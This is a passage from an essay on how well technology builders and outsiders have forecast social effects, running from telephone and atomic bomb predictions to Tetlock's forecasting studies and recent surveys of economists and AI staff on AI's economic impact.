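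Ogburn claimed only that there would be slightly fewer births than there would have been without aircraft, so the sharp rise in the American birth rate in the years after he wrote doesn't show that he was wrong. His mistake was to assume that ordinary families would buy aeroplanes, and an aircraft salesman could have told him many of the reasons they wouldn't. Aeroplanes cost too much, pilots needed long training, and a family that had flown somewhere still needed a car at the other end.

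He did better in 1937, as head of a committee that prepared a government report on new inventions. The report listed 13 that might soon have important social effects, including "steep-flight" aircraft, which could take off and land in a small space. Helicopters later became important in war and rescue work, though not in family life. The list did not include the jet engine, which engineers in Britain and Germany first ran that same year. It did include the mechanical cotton picker, and the report asked, without making a prediction, whether the machine would send surplus Southern workers into the cities of the North and West. This was an excellent question, because some four to five million Black Americans left the South between 1940 and 1970, though historians disagree about how much the cotton picker caused this.

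Pool's rule helps explain why Ogburn's cotton forecast was better than his aviation forecast. Cotton planters already paid for picking by hand, so anyone could compare the cost of the machine with the cost of the workers it would replace. Forecasters couldn't make a similar comparison for the family aeroplane because nobody was paying for one yet.

### Where knowledge of customers helped

Hubbard, Vail and Sarnoff fit Pool's explanation well because each understood enough about the machine and knew how people paid for something similar. Gray understood the machine but did not see a market for it. Ogburn knew a great deal about society but misjudged the cost of owning a plane.

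Western Union is the difficult case, since it employed some of the best electrical inventors in America and had more paying customers than any rival. But the customers it knew were people who sent telegrams, and the telephone succeeded partly with people who never sent any, or who wanted to say things they would not have put in a telegram. Modern market research has failed in the same way. Caslon Analytics reports that the consulting firm McKinsey predicted in 1981 that the United States would have fewer than a million mobile phone users in 2001. The actual number was around 130 million. Asking customers about a heavy, expensive telephone reveals little about what they will do with a light, cheap one. Pool's rule should therefore also require the forecaster to have some idea of how far the price will fall and how much the product will improve. Builders are often the best people to ask about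 that, although they don't always know.

The rule also explains forecasts of adoption better than forecasts of its effects. It helps to explain who foresaw a national telephone network or a radio in every living room, but it explains much less about forecasts of peace. Carty, Marconi and Orville Wright were all wrong about peace, and more information about prices would not have corrected them, because they assumed that people who could talk to each other, or see each other's armies, would stop wanting to fight. Wells did not assume this, and his advantage over the Wrights had nothing to do with customers.

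A larger sample could change these conclusions, because historians have mostly kept the papers of people who succeeded. Vail's letter about a grand system survives in the history of a company that built one. If the founders of a dozen failed telephone companies also promised to connect the whole country, his letter was ordinary sales talk and his firm was the one that succeeded. In an 1879 report, Hubbard told stockholders that the original association's only capital had been its patents. Businessmen in that position had to describe a large future whether or not they believed in it.

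Counting only successes could also make outsiders look like better forecasters than builders when they are worse. Suppose 20 builders made predictions about the telephone and 6 were right, while 2,000 outsiders did so and 12 were right. A historian who collected good forecasts would find twice as many from outsiders, but the builders' success rate would be 30% and the outsiders' 0.6%. Neither Pool's study nor the cases here include a count of everyone who made a prediction.

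Researchers could get closer to an answer by collecting every prediction from a few newspapers and engineering journals in fixed years, adding letters from companies that failed, and removing names and occupations before historians score each one. Book and Frontani collected 244 predictions about the Internet from the press of the early 1990s, so a project of this size is feasible. But a search limited to newspapers and magazines would find Carty's published prophecy of universal brotherhood and miss Vail's letter to his subordinate and Sarnoff's memo, which were private at the time. If builders are more careful in private than in public, such a search would make them look like worse forecasters than they were.

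## Scientists on the atomic bomb and the computer

The physicists who worked on the atomic bomb wrote down how they expected it to affect world politics before anyone had used one. Much of this was secret advice to governments, so it resembles Vail's letter to his subordinate more than a newspaper prediction. These forecasts are the best historical evidence that builders can predict social effects.

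### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two exiles from Nazi rule working in Birmingham, realised that a bomb could be made from nearly pure uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. In *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* they explained to the British government how it would work. They said they did not feel competent to discuss the bomb's strategic value, but they drew several political conclusions.

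Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls thought that using the bomb would kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain. They also thought that no shelter could protect a population, so the best reply to a German bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They therefore wanted Britain to start production quickly, even if it never intended to attack with the weapon.

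The Frisch–Peierls memorandum of 1940 correctly predicted that an atomic bomb would kill many civilians. About 140,000 people had died at Hiroshima within five months. The memorandum suggested that civilian deaths might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use, but the British government agreed in July 1945 to its use against Japan. The memorandum also proposed countering a German bomb with the threat of a similar one. This idea became the basis of nuclear deterrence, which every nuclear power later adopted in some form. Germany had a bomb project, as Frisch and Peierls feared, but it never came close to success.

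Their physics was less accurate than their political argument. They thought about a pound of uranium-235 would be enough for an explosion, which was roughly 30 times too little. They had overestimated by a factor of three how readily a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. The true critical radius was therefore three times larger, which made the critical mass 27 times larger, because mass grows with the cube of the radius. Early cost estimates were also far too low. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that British scientists in 1941 priced a plant making ten bombs a year at $20 million, and that the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. These errors did not affect the political argument, which depended only on whether one bomb could destroy a city.

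### Szilard and Wells

H. G. Wells, an outsider, had imagined atomic war long before this in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, after learning about radioactivity from a popular book by the chemist Frederick Soddy. In the novel, industry runs on atomic energy, atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a 1956 war, and the survivors set up a world government.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* in Berlin in 1932. In his *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalls seeing a newspaper report the following year in which Ernest Rutherford, then the most eminent nuclear physicist, dismissed industrial atomic energy as "moonshine". Szilard was thinking about this while crossing a London street when he had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. He assigned his patent to the British Admiralty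 to keep it secret, because he knew from Wells what it could lead to. Wells had foreseen more than Rutherford admitted in public, although Ord mentions some evidence that Rutherford privately worried about atomic weapons.

In March 1945, Szilard prepared a memorandum for President Roosevelt warning that the bomb might weaken America's position, because an enemy could smuggle bombs in along the coast and drive them into the cities by truck. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes the memorandum at length. No government is known to have done this. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on bombers instead, and by 1960 both had missiles that could cross oceans. But Szilard was right that American cities would become vulnerable in a way they had never been.

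He was more precise that September in a Chicago address, *General Considerations Concerning the Atomic Bomb* (1945). He thought it more likely than not that within six years the Soviet Union could have bombs equal to 10 million tons of TNT, enough to destroy every major American city. That is equivalent to about 500 Nagasaki-type bombs. Later estimates put the Soviet stockpile in 1951 at about 25 bombs, so he was right that the Soviet Union could have atomic bombs by then, but his number was far too high.

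Szilard judged the size of future bombs better. The radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the explosive power, so if 10,000 tons of TNT destroys buildings within a mile, destroying them within ten miles takes 1,000 times as much, or 10 million tons. Szilard said this would require new inventions, but he would not rule them out within ten years. The United States tested a bomb of about that power in 1952.

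His political forecasts became less reliable the further they moved from the weapon. He proposed moving 30 to 70 million Americans out of the big cities over ten years, and said that peace could last more than a generation only under a world government. In *To Stalin*, a 1947 open letter, he wrote that if relations kept deteriorating for six months, events would more likely than not escape both governments' control. Relations did get worse, but the two countries never fought the war he feared.

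The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't prove that the danger was small. If the risk had been 1% every year, there would still have been a 44% chance (0.99⁸¹) of getting through 81 years without one. But Szilard had described world government as a condition of peace, and so far, without a world government, the great powers have avoided fighting each other directly on a large scale.

### Bohr's case for openness

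The Danish physicist Niels Bohr joined the British and American atomic bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. He gave Roosevelt a memorandum dated 3 July 1944, which he later quoted in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). He predicted that the bomb would completely change warfare and that nations would compete to build it unless they agreed on control. In that case, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He thought ordinary inspections would not be enough, so governments would have to open their industries and military preparations to one another. He wanted the allies to raise this with the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready.

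Roosevelt listened, but Winston Churchill rejected Bohr's idea. In September 1944, the two leaders agreed in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* to keep the matter secret and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

Bohr was right about the competition and the difficulty of control. The United Nations talks failed after the war, and inspection was one of the main obstacles. He was less convincing about what an early approach to Moscow would achieve. In March 1945 he wrote that, once governments had considered the consequences of refusing, "an understanding could hardly fail to result". J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the design of the bomb at Los Alamos, admired Bohr's plan. But he wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that nothing he knew of Stalin gave "any shred of hope" that it would have worked. Nobody tried the plan, so Bohr's forecast remains untested.

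Bohr also expected the bomb to become much easier to build. Oppenheimer thought this had happened less than Bohr supposed, and only five countries had tested one by the end of 1964. Bohr's hope that atomic energy would eventually revolutionise industry and transport has fared worse. Nuclear reactors supply about a tenth of the world's electricity, but they have hardly affected transport apart from naval ships and some icebreakers. The most famous promise of cheap atomic power came from a financier rather than a physicist. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the American Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1954 that people's children would have electricity "too cheap to meter".

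The politicians may not have understood the bomb's politics any better than the scientists did. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, had spent more than two decades in Congress. According to Byers, Byrnes told Szilard that having the bomb would make the Russians more manageable in eastern Europe. The Soviet Union tightened its control there over the next three years, while the United States had the only atomic bombs. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, came closer to the scientists' view. In his *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), he called it practically certain that the United States could not keep its monopoly indefinitely.

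### The Franck Report

On 11 June 1945, a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government the fullest forecast. *The Franck Report* (1945) argued against a surprise attack on a Japanese city and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place instead.

Franck and colleagues mainly predicted that America could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years. Scientists in other countries already knew the basic physics, and a country as large as the Soviet Union would almost certainly find uranium. Without an agreement, they expected an arms race to begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". It started even earlier, when Truman told Stalin about a powerful new weapon at Potsdam in July and Stalin privately told his advisers to speed up their own bomb project, according to the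 Nuclear Museum. Soviet spies had also been reporting on the American project for years, so the Soviet government already knew a great deal when Franck and colleagues hoped that postponing a demonstration would leave other countries guessing.

They were also too cautious about the bomb's power. They expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence", but the Nagasaki bomb had about that power two months later. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, knew more about the first bombs. In April he had told Stimson, in a memorandum on atomic fission bombs (1945), to expect between 5,000 and 20,000 tons at first and perhaps 100,000 eventually. But his highest estimate was far too low, since a bomb tested in 1952 was about 100 times as powerful.

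The committee misjudged public opinion. It doubted that Americans would support being the first to use such a weapon on civilians, but 85% approved of the bombings in a Gallup poll that August. It also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight. Japan surrendered six days after the bombing of Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union had also just attacked it, and historians disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet attack mattered more.

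Franck and colleagues disagreed with Frisch and Peierls about deterrence. They thought that a country that feared a stronger rival might be tempted to strike first, so America could protect itself only through international control or by dispersing its cities and industries. America did neither on anything like the scale they had in mind. The committee did not foresee that the nuclear powers would eventually put missiles in submarines and underground silos so that they could retaliate after an attack. This greatly reduced the advantage of striking first.

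### How soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb

The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Physicists, soldiers and intelligence officers had forecast the date, so their estimates can be compared. Most of the estimates below come from the historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* Irving Langmuir's comes from Time's *World War III Preview*, and the 1946 intelligence estimate comes from a history on the CIA's website.

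| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 1948–49 | About right |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65, probably 1965 | 11 to 16 years late |
| Langmuir, an industrial chemist | 1946 | 1949 | About right |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | About two years late |
| American intelligence | October 1946 | 1950–53 | Up to four years late |
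| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest | At least two years late |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953 | About four years late |

Groves was as much a builder as the physicists and knew more secrets than any of them, including that his organisation controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. He also had a low opinion of Soviet industry, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that American industrialists told him the Soviets lacked the facilities for an atomic bomb project. The physicists had met leading Soviet scientists before the war and thought them as capable as those at Los Alamos, and Langmuir had visited the Soviet Union in 1945. Knowing the Soviet scientists seems to have been more useful for forecasting than knowing every detail of the American factories.

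But Gordin thinks the physicists were partly right by accident. The shortages that Groves predicted did slow the Soviet project, but he had not allowed for Stalin's willingness to force a ruined economy to build the bomb however much the population suffered. Espionage also helped, and Ord cites estimates that it saved one to two years. Without it, the test might have come between August 1950 and August 1951, closer to Bethe and Seitz's forecast than to the Franck committee's.

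Some physicists also forecast badly. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and later called this a bad guess. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) names the Air Force as the one institution that got the date right. However, Gordin points out that the Air Force, whose planes would carry America's bombs, had an interest in an early Soviet threat, and the Navy in a late one.

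It was also often unclear what people were forecasting. Gordin lists Szilard's testimony to Congress in October 1945 as an estimate of six years, but in Chicago the month before, Szilard had estimated six years for a large arsenal. He thought a single bomb might take only two and a half years if knowledge were the only obstacle.

### Wiener on automation and jobs

The social effects of computers are harder to forecast, because they depend on millions of employers, workers and users. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worked on the automatic aiming of anti-aircraft guns. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he predicted that computing machines would devalue the human brain in routine decisions, as earlier machines had devalued the human arm. The next year he wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, that automatic factories would cause disastrous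 unemployment, and guessed that it would come in ten to twenty years. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he said this unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke".

Wiener was right about which work was vulnerable. Economists later found that computers had replaced many routine clerical and factory tasks. But American unemployment was 3.5% in 1969, at the end of the twenty years his forecast covered, compared with about 25% in 1933. He overestimated how fast factories would automate and gave too little weight to the new jobs that appeared as the economy grew.

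Outsiders disagreed about the effects of automation. In 1964 a group that included the economist Gunnar Myrdal warned President Johnson that automation was breaking the link between jobs and income. Two years later a national commission of economists, businessmen and union leaders concluded that technology eliminates jobs but not work. The commission's conclusion was closer to the truth for the rest of the century, so knowledge of economics helped, though economists could still forecast wrongly.

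### Licklider, Taylor and Baran on networks

J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor published "The Computer as a Communication Device" in 1968, when only small groups shared computers. Both had trained in psychology and directed the American defence department office that funded much of the country's computer research. Taylor had already begun the project that became ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, so they were partly describing their own plans.

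In "The Computer as a Communication Device" (1968), J.C.R. Licklider and Robert Taylor predicted that people would form online communities around common interests rather than location, and work together remotely through shared files. They also worried that if only a favoured few could get online, the network would widen differences in intellectual opportunity. All of this happened to some extent, and their worry about access anticipated later arguments about unequal access to the internet.

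"The Computer as a Communication Device", a 1968 paper by J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, predicted that people would be happier online because they could choose their companions by shared interests. It also included a joke that unemployment would disappear because everyone would be needed to fix the software. Licklider and Taylor did not consider that fraudsters, bullies and political extremists could use the same network to find victims and one another. The online communities they had seen consisted mostly of researchers who had good reasons to cooperate.

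Paul Baran worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the American military, where he had designed a communications network to survive a nuclear attack. In 1966 he testified to Congress about privacy. The government was considering a National Data Center to combine federal records, and critics such as the journalist Vance Packard feared it would create one enormous file on every citizen. Baran argued that stopping the centre would not remove the danger, because separate computers could do much the same thing once connected. He recommended encryption and independent checks on who was using the files.

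The government never built the centre, but companies and agencies later combined records from many separate databases, much as Baran had feared. He was thinking mainly of files that organisations already kept, such as police, tax and credit records. He did not foresee that people would give companies their photographs, opinions and movements in exchange for free services funded by advertising. Packard also saw the threat to privacy, but Baran understood networks well enough to see that the threat did not depend on a central file.

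### Physics, the number of deciders and wide reading

One explanation for this mixed record is that builders forecast well when an effect follows closely from the machine and few people decide the outcome. The forecast about shelters is the clearest case, because a physicist could calculate what an explosion would do to a city. Baran's warning also fits, because linked computers can search each other's files and a few large organisations decide whether to link them. Wiener, Licklider and Taylor had to predict what millions of people would do, and they got more wrong. This agrees with the earlier three-factor example, in which a builder's knowledge is most useful when adoption and the response are nearly certain.

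But having few decision-makers did not make world government predictable. Control requires every great power to agree, so a single refusal is enough to begin an arms race. If five powers each had an independent 70% chance of accepting inspection, the chance that at least one refused would be 83%. The physicists could therefore be right about the arms race without special insight into any one government. They were wrong to assume that a great enough danger would make governments cooperate.

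Domestic politics was even harder to forecast. Harold Urey, a chemist who had led part of the bomb project, predicted in 1946 that Americans would lose their liberties to a military dictatorship long before any bombs fell. No dictatorship came. The scientists were right about the bomb, however, and after the Soviet test Urey said that they "were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right", as Time's *Striking Twelve* reports.

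Wide reading and experience outside physics may also have helped. Szilard moved his money out of Germany in 1930 after hearing a banker's speech about reparations, and three years later he helped economists find posts for refugee scholars. Wiener had a doctorate in philosophy. But Szilard's favourite novel contained both atomic bombs and a world government, so this reading may have encouraged his worst forecast as well as his best.

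The scientists whom historians quote were also unusual. Byers writes that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue once Germany was losing. The physicist Richard Feynman admitted that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined. The Chicago scientists had largely finished their main work and had time to discuss politics, but even they were divided. Compton, who directed their laboratory, sat on the panel that saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb on Japan, and in 1946 he proposed a world police force armed with atomic bombs. A government that asked a random physicist in 1945 might not have heard the views in the Franck Report.

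### Comparisons with AI

Ord draws lessons from the bomb for AI, but warns that AI is not a weapon and that nobody is developing it during a world war. He thinks Roosevelt made a large mistake by excluding the bomb's scientists from policy, because much of the best thinking about the weapon came from them. This supports asking AI builders about political dangers, though Ord's reason is partly that the politicians spent so little time on the subject. He also estimates that secrets leaked from the British and American projects within two months to two years. If AI laboratories are no better at keeping secrets, a laboratory that leaves safety work until just before it builds a very powerful system may have little time to do it before rivals catch up.

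Gordin's comparison gives more reason to doubt forecasts of dates. He thinks the Soviet bomb was much easier to predict than artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). American forecasters were watching one country try to build a device the Americans already understood. AI companies keep secrets from one another, and people who predict general intelligence often mean different things by it. Gordin also noticed that people who said in 1945 that the Soviet bomb was "five years" away were still saying so in 1947 and 1949.

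## How specialists and generalists score when forecasts are checked

The historical cases can't give a success rate for builders or for anyone else, because nobody counted everyone who made predictions about the telephone or the atomic bomb. Studies that collect dated forecasts in advance can provide one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known such study and described it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Between the mid-1980s and 2003, he collected about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who earned a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He asked, for instance, whether apartheid would end without violence and whether Canada would break up. Most questions had three possible answers, such as a rise, a fall or little change in a country's defence spending.

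### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock asked the experts about countries and subjects both inside and outside their specialism. Specialists did hardly better than experts from other fields who followed the news, and he concluded that extra knowledge stops improving forecasts "disconcertingly quickly". Some knowledge did help, since Berkeley undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did clearly worse than either group. But simple rules, such as assuming a recent trend would continue, beat most of the experts.

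Many of them were also overconfident. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. Overconfidence makes a Brier score much worse. Suppose an expert is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions but always says she is 95% sure. Her average score is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% to everything. If she had said 70% each time, she would have scored 0.21.

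Tetlock found that experts' experience, academic degrees and political opinions were weak predictors of their accuracy, and that their style of thinking was a better one. He used a questionnaire to place them between "hedgehogs" and "foxes", terms the philosopher Isaiah Berlin took from an ancient Greek saying. Hedgehogs know one big thing and explain most events with it, while foxes know many things, combine several explanations and admit mistakes more quickly. Foxes forecast better. Specialist knowledge helped foxes a little but made hedgehogs less accurate, especially on long-range questions in their own field. Hedgehogs seem to have used what they knew to find more reasons for what they already believed.

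An inventor who has spent 20 years on one machine may be tempted to think like a hedgehog. Marconi's belief that radio would end war and Orville Wright's similar hope for the aeroplane both look like hedgehog forecasts. However, Tetlock did not study inventors, and very few of his questions were about technology. Hedgehogs also make bolder predictions than foxes, so when an upheaval comes, a hedgehog may be one of the few people who predicted it.

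From 2011 to 2015 Tetlock helped run a much larger team of volunteers in a forecasting tournament for American intelligence agencies. The term *superforecaster* came from this tournament and means a generalist with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Most superforecasters finished in the top 2% in one year of the tournament, and they generally stayed accurate in later years. They are often said to have beaten intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%. That figure compares a carefully weighted average of the superforecasters' forecasts with a small prediction market among the analysts, so some of the gap may come from how the organisers combined the forecasts. Forecasters in the tournament also seldom had to predict more than about a year ahead, whereas a technology's social effects often take decades.

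### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

A longer test comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his Hudson Institute colleague Anthony Wiener. They listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. The list included pocket telephones, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

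Richard Albright, a specialist in technology planning, reported in 2002 that fewer than half of the 100 forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list were good and timely, meaning that the innovation had arrived by 2000. If Kahn and Wiener's "very likely" meant a probability of 80%, about 80 of the forecasts should have been right. About 80% of those in computing and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

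Kahn and Wiener did not design computers, so their success in forecasting them supports the case for generalists. But computers were also unusually easy to forecast, because they had been getting cheaper and more powerful at a steady rate. Anyone who knew this could extend the trend, as Luc Soete said of chip designers. There was no such trend for artificial moons. When a technology is improving steadily and publicly, an informed outsider may forecast its capabilities almost as well as a builder can.

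Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 items was mainly about capabilities, not social effects. Nobody gave the same items to engineers at the time, so we don't know whether builders would have forecast them more accurately than Kahn and Wiener did.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, has compared specialists with generalists on the same questions. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 participants forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, there were two groups of participants, experts in fields relevant to these dangers and superforecasters.

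*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the institute's results for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Specialists answering questions in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily have been due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, which would put a person at about the 3rd percentile.

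The groups differed more on AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three standard language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
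| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, but the specialists' forecasts were closer. If we treat the table's figures as yes-or-no forecasts, the specialists' average Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. The four questions are not independent tests, though, because a person who expected language models to stop improving would have got all of them wrong.

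Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50, and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

Specialists therefore expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields. They were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, which advanced quickly, and less accurate on climate technology, which did not. The AI specialists may have known something the others had missed, but general optimism about new technology would produce the same pattern. Six results are too few to tell which explanation is right. The institute would need many more questions on which specialists could be either too optimistic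 or too pessimistic.

Individual forecasters in the tournament, like Tetlock's earlier experts, failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. A forecaster who predicts no nuclear war every year, for example, scores very well until a war occurs.

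The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 20%, 60% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.27, while the median forecast of 60% scores a better 0.16. Taking the median helps much less when nearly everyone makes the same mistake, as they did about AI, than when people make different ones. Even the combined forecasts did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

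The organisers had also hoped to find out whether accurate short-term forecasters agreed about the long-term dangers. These forecasters disagreed, and the correlations between a person's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of risks by 2100 were all close to zero. If one forecaster thinks AI is very dangerous and another thinks it is nearly harmless, we can't yet use their scores from 2025 to decide between them.

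These results are hard to apply to builders. A nuclear weapons analyst and a climate economist both count as domain experts, but neither builds the technology in question, and the Forecasting Research Institute's published comparison does not separate builders from other experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* sums up the result as "overall performance parity". That is fair for the 38 resolved questions, but they mainly covered test scores, energy costs and weapons, and few if any were about a technology's effects on work, politics or culture. The questions due in 2030 will help a little more because they include labour force participation in rich countries.

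### Economists and AI staff on the same questions

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked directly about social effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry workers, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey took about eight hours, and experts received $100 an hour for at least part of that time. Tetlock is a co-author, and much of the modern evidence on this subject comes from his collaborators.

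The builders in this study are the 27 industry staff, mainly researchers and engineers at companies that make leading AI models and at well-funded start-ups. Karger and colleagues sent roughly 2,200 invitations to such people, counting duplicates. Only 30 completed the survey, and three of them later failed the entry criteria. Engineers willing to spend a working day on economic forecasts may be more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so the sample may make builders look better informed than they usually are.

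Respondents considered three possible states of AI in 2030:

- *Slow progress.* AI is a capable assistant. It can review scientific literature as well as a good doctoral student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- *Moderate progress.* AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and it helps run laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells. Robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
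- *Rapid progress.* AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in almost any home or factory.

The scenarios describe AI capabilities. An AI system counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person, but firms did not have to be using it. This let Karger and colleagues ask separately how likely each scenario was and how it would affect the economy if it came about. Answers to the second question are conditional forecasts, which cover adoption and everything after it.

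The groups largely agreed about how likely the technology was to progress. Economists gave an average probability of 61% to moderate or rapid progress, AI experts (the industry staff and the policy researchers together) 62%, the public 59% and superforecasters 55%. Economists gave rapid progress alone a 14% probability.

They also agreed that the economy would look fairly normal in 2030. When no particular scenario was assumed, every group's median forecast for annual growth was between 2.4% and 2.5%. Economists wrote that electricity, cars and personal computers had taken decades to raise productivity, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips.

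If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% for 2050, and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. An economy doubles in about 20 years at 3.5% and in about 13 and a half years at 5.3%. The median economist's forecast was still below the average US growth rate of about 4% between 1951 and 1973.

The two groups agreed more closely on jobs. The main measure was the *labour force participation rate*, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was about 62% at the time. Under rapid AI progress, economists expected it to fall to 55% by 2050 and AI experts expected 54%. Economists expected 59.2% under slow progress, so they attributed roughly four points of the fall to faster AI, or about 10 million people in the current population.

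AI experts did expect more unemployment, which counts only people looking for work. Their median forecast for 2050 under rapid progress was 8%, compared with 6% among economists. Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years, which is higher than either median. A famous founder may therefore give a more dramatic answer about jobs than most people in the AI field would.

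The gaps between these groups are small compared with the differences within them. When economists forecast growth in 2050 under rapid progress, the middle half of their answers ran from 3.0% to 4.5%. For AI experts, that range was 3.1% to 10%. The two groups' medians differ by 1.8 percentage points, but two AI experts chosen at random could easily differ by more. Knowing that a forecaster works on AI is therefore only a weak clue to what they expect.

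According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), those who expected the most growth by 2030 tended to write about scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh any problems with population or politics. Some doubted that American GDP would still be a sensible measure in such a world.

### What the economists disagreed about

Two economists can forecast different economic growth because they expect different AI capabilities, or because they expect the same capabilities but disagree about their effects. Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition to separate these two sources of disagreement.

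1. Each economist gives a best guess for growth, a low figure and a high figure, both overall and for rapid progress. These answers, with the probability the economist gives to rapid progress, imply a range for the two slower scenarios combined.
2. The researchers pool everyone's ranges and calculate the total variance, which is the average squared distance from the overall mean.
3. They split the variance into uncertainty, which each economist admits to having, and disagreement, which is the difference between one economist and another.
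4. They split the disagreement again. One part comes from different views about how likely rapid progress is. The other comes from different views about growth if a given scenario happens.

For growth in 2030, the economists' own uncertainty accounted for about 84% of the variance. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress for only 0.3%. The economists therefore disagreed almost entirely about the effects of progress.

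For example, suppose two economists agree that growth will be 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.4% without it, but one gives rapid progress a probability of 20% and the other 10%. Their overall forecasts are 2.58% and 2.49%, a difference of only 0.09 percentage points. Two others might agree completely about AI but expect growth of 2% and 3% in the most likely scenario, so that their overall forecasts differ by almost a full point.

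The method can produce the opposite result. Karger and colleagues give an example with two invented forecasters. The first gives rapid progress a 40% probability and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise. The second gives it a 10% probability and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. The difference between the scenarios then accounts for 89% of the variance, and the forecasters disagree mainly about AI. So the finding about real economists depends on their view that even rapid progress would change growth only moderately.

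Tom Cunningham, an economist who compared published forecasts of AI and growth, concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues dispute this, but they accept that their sample may have missed the most extreme opinions. Cunningham's comparison included forecasts from people who expect very capable AI to cause an economic explosion. Karger and colleagues also point out that two people can imagine different machines when they read the same description of rapid progress, and that some of the apparent disagreement about economics is then really about AI. They think this effect was small, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

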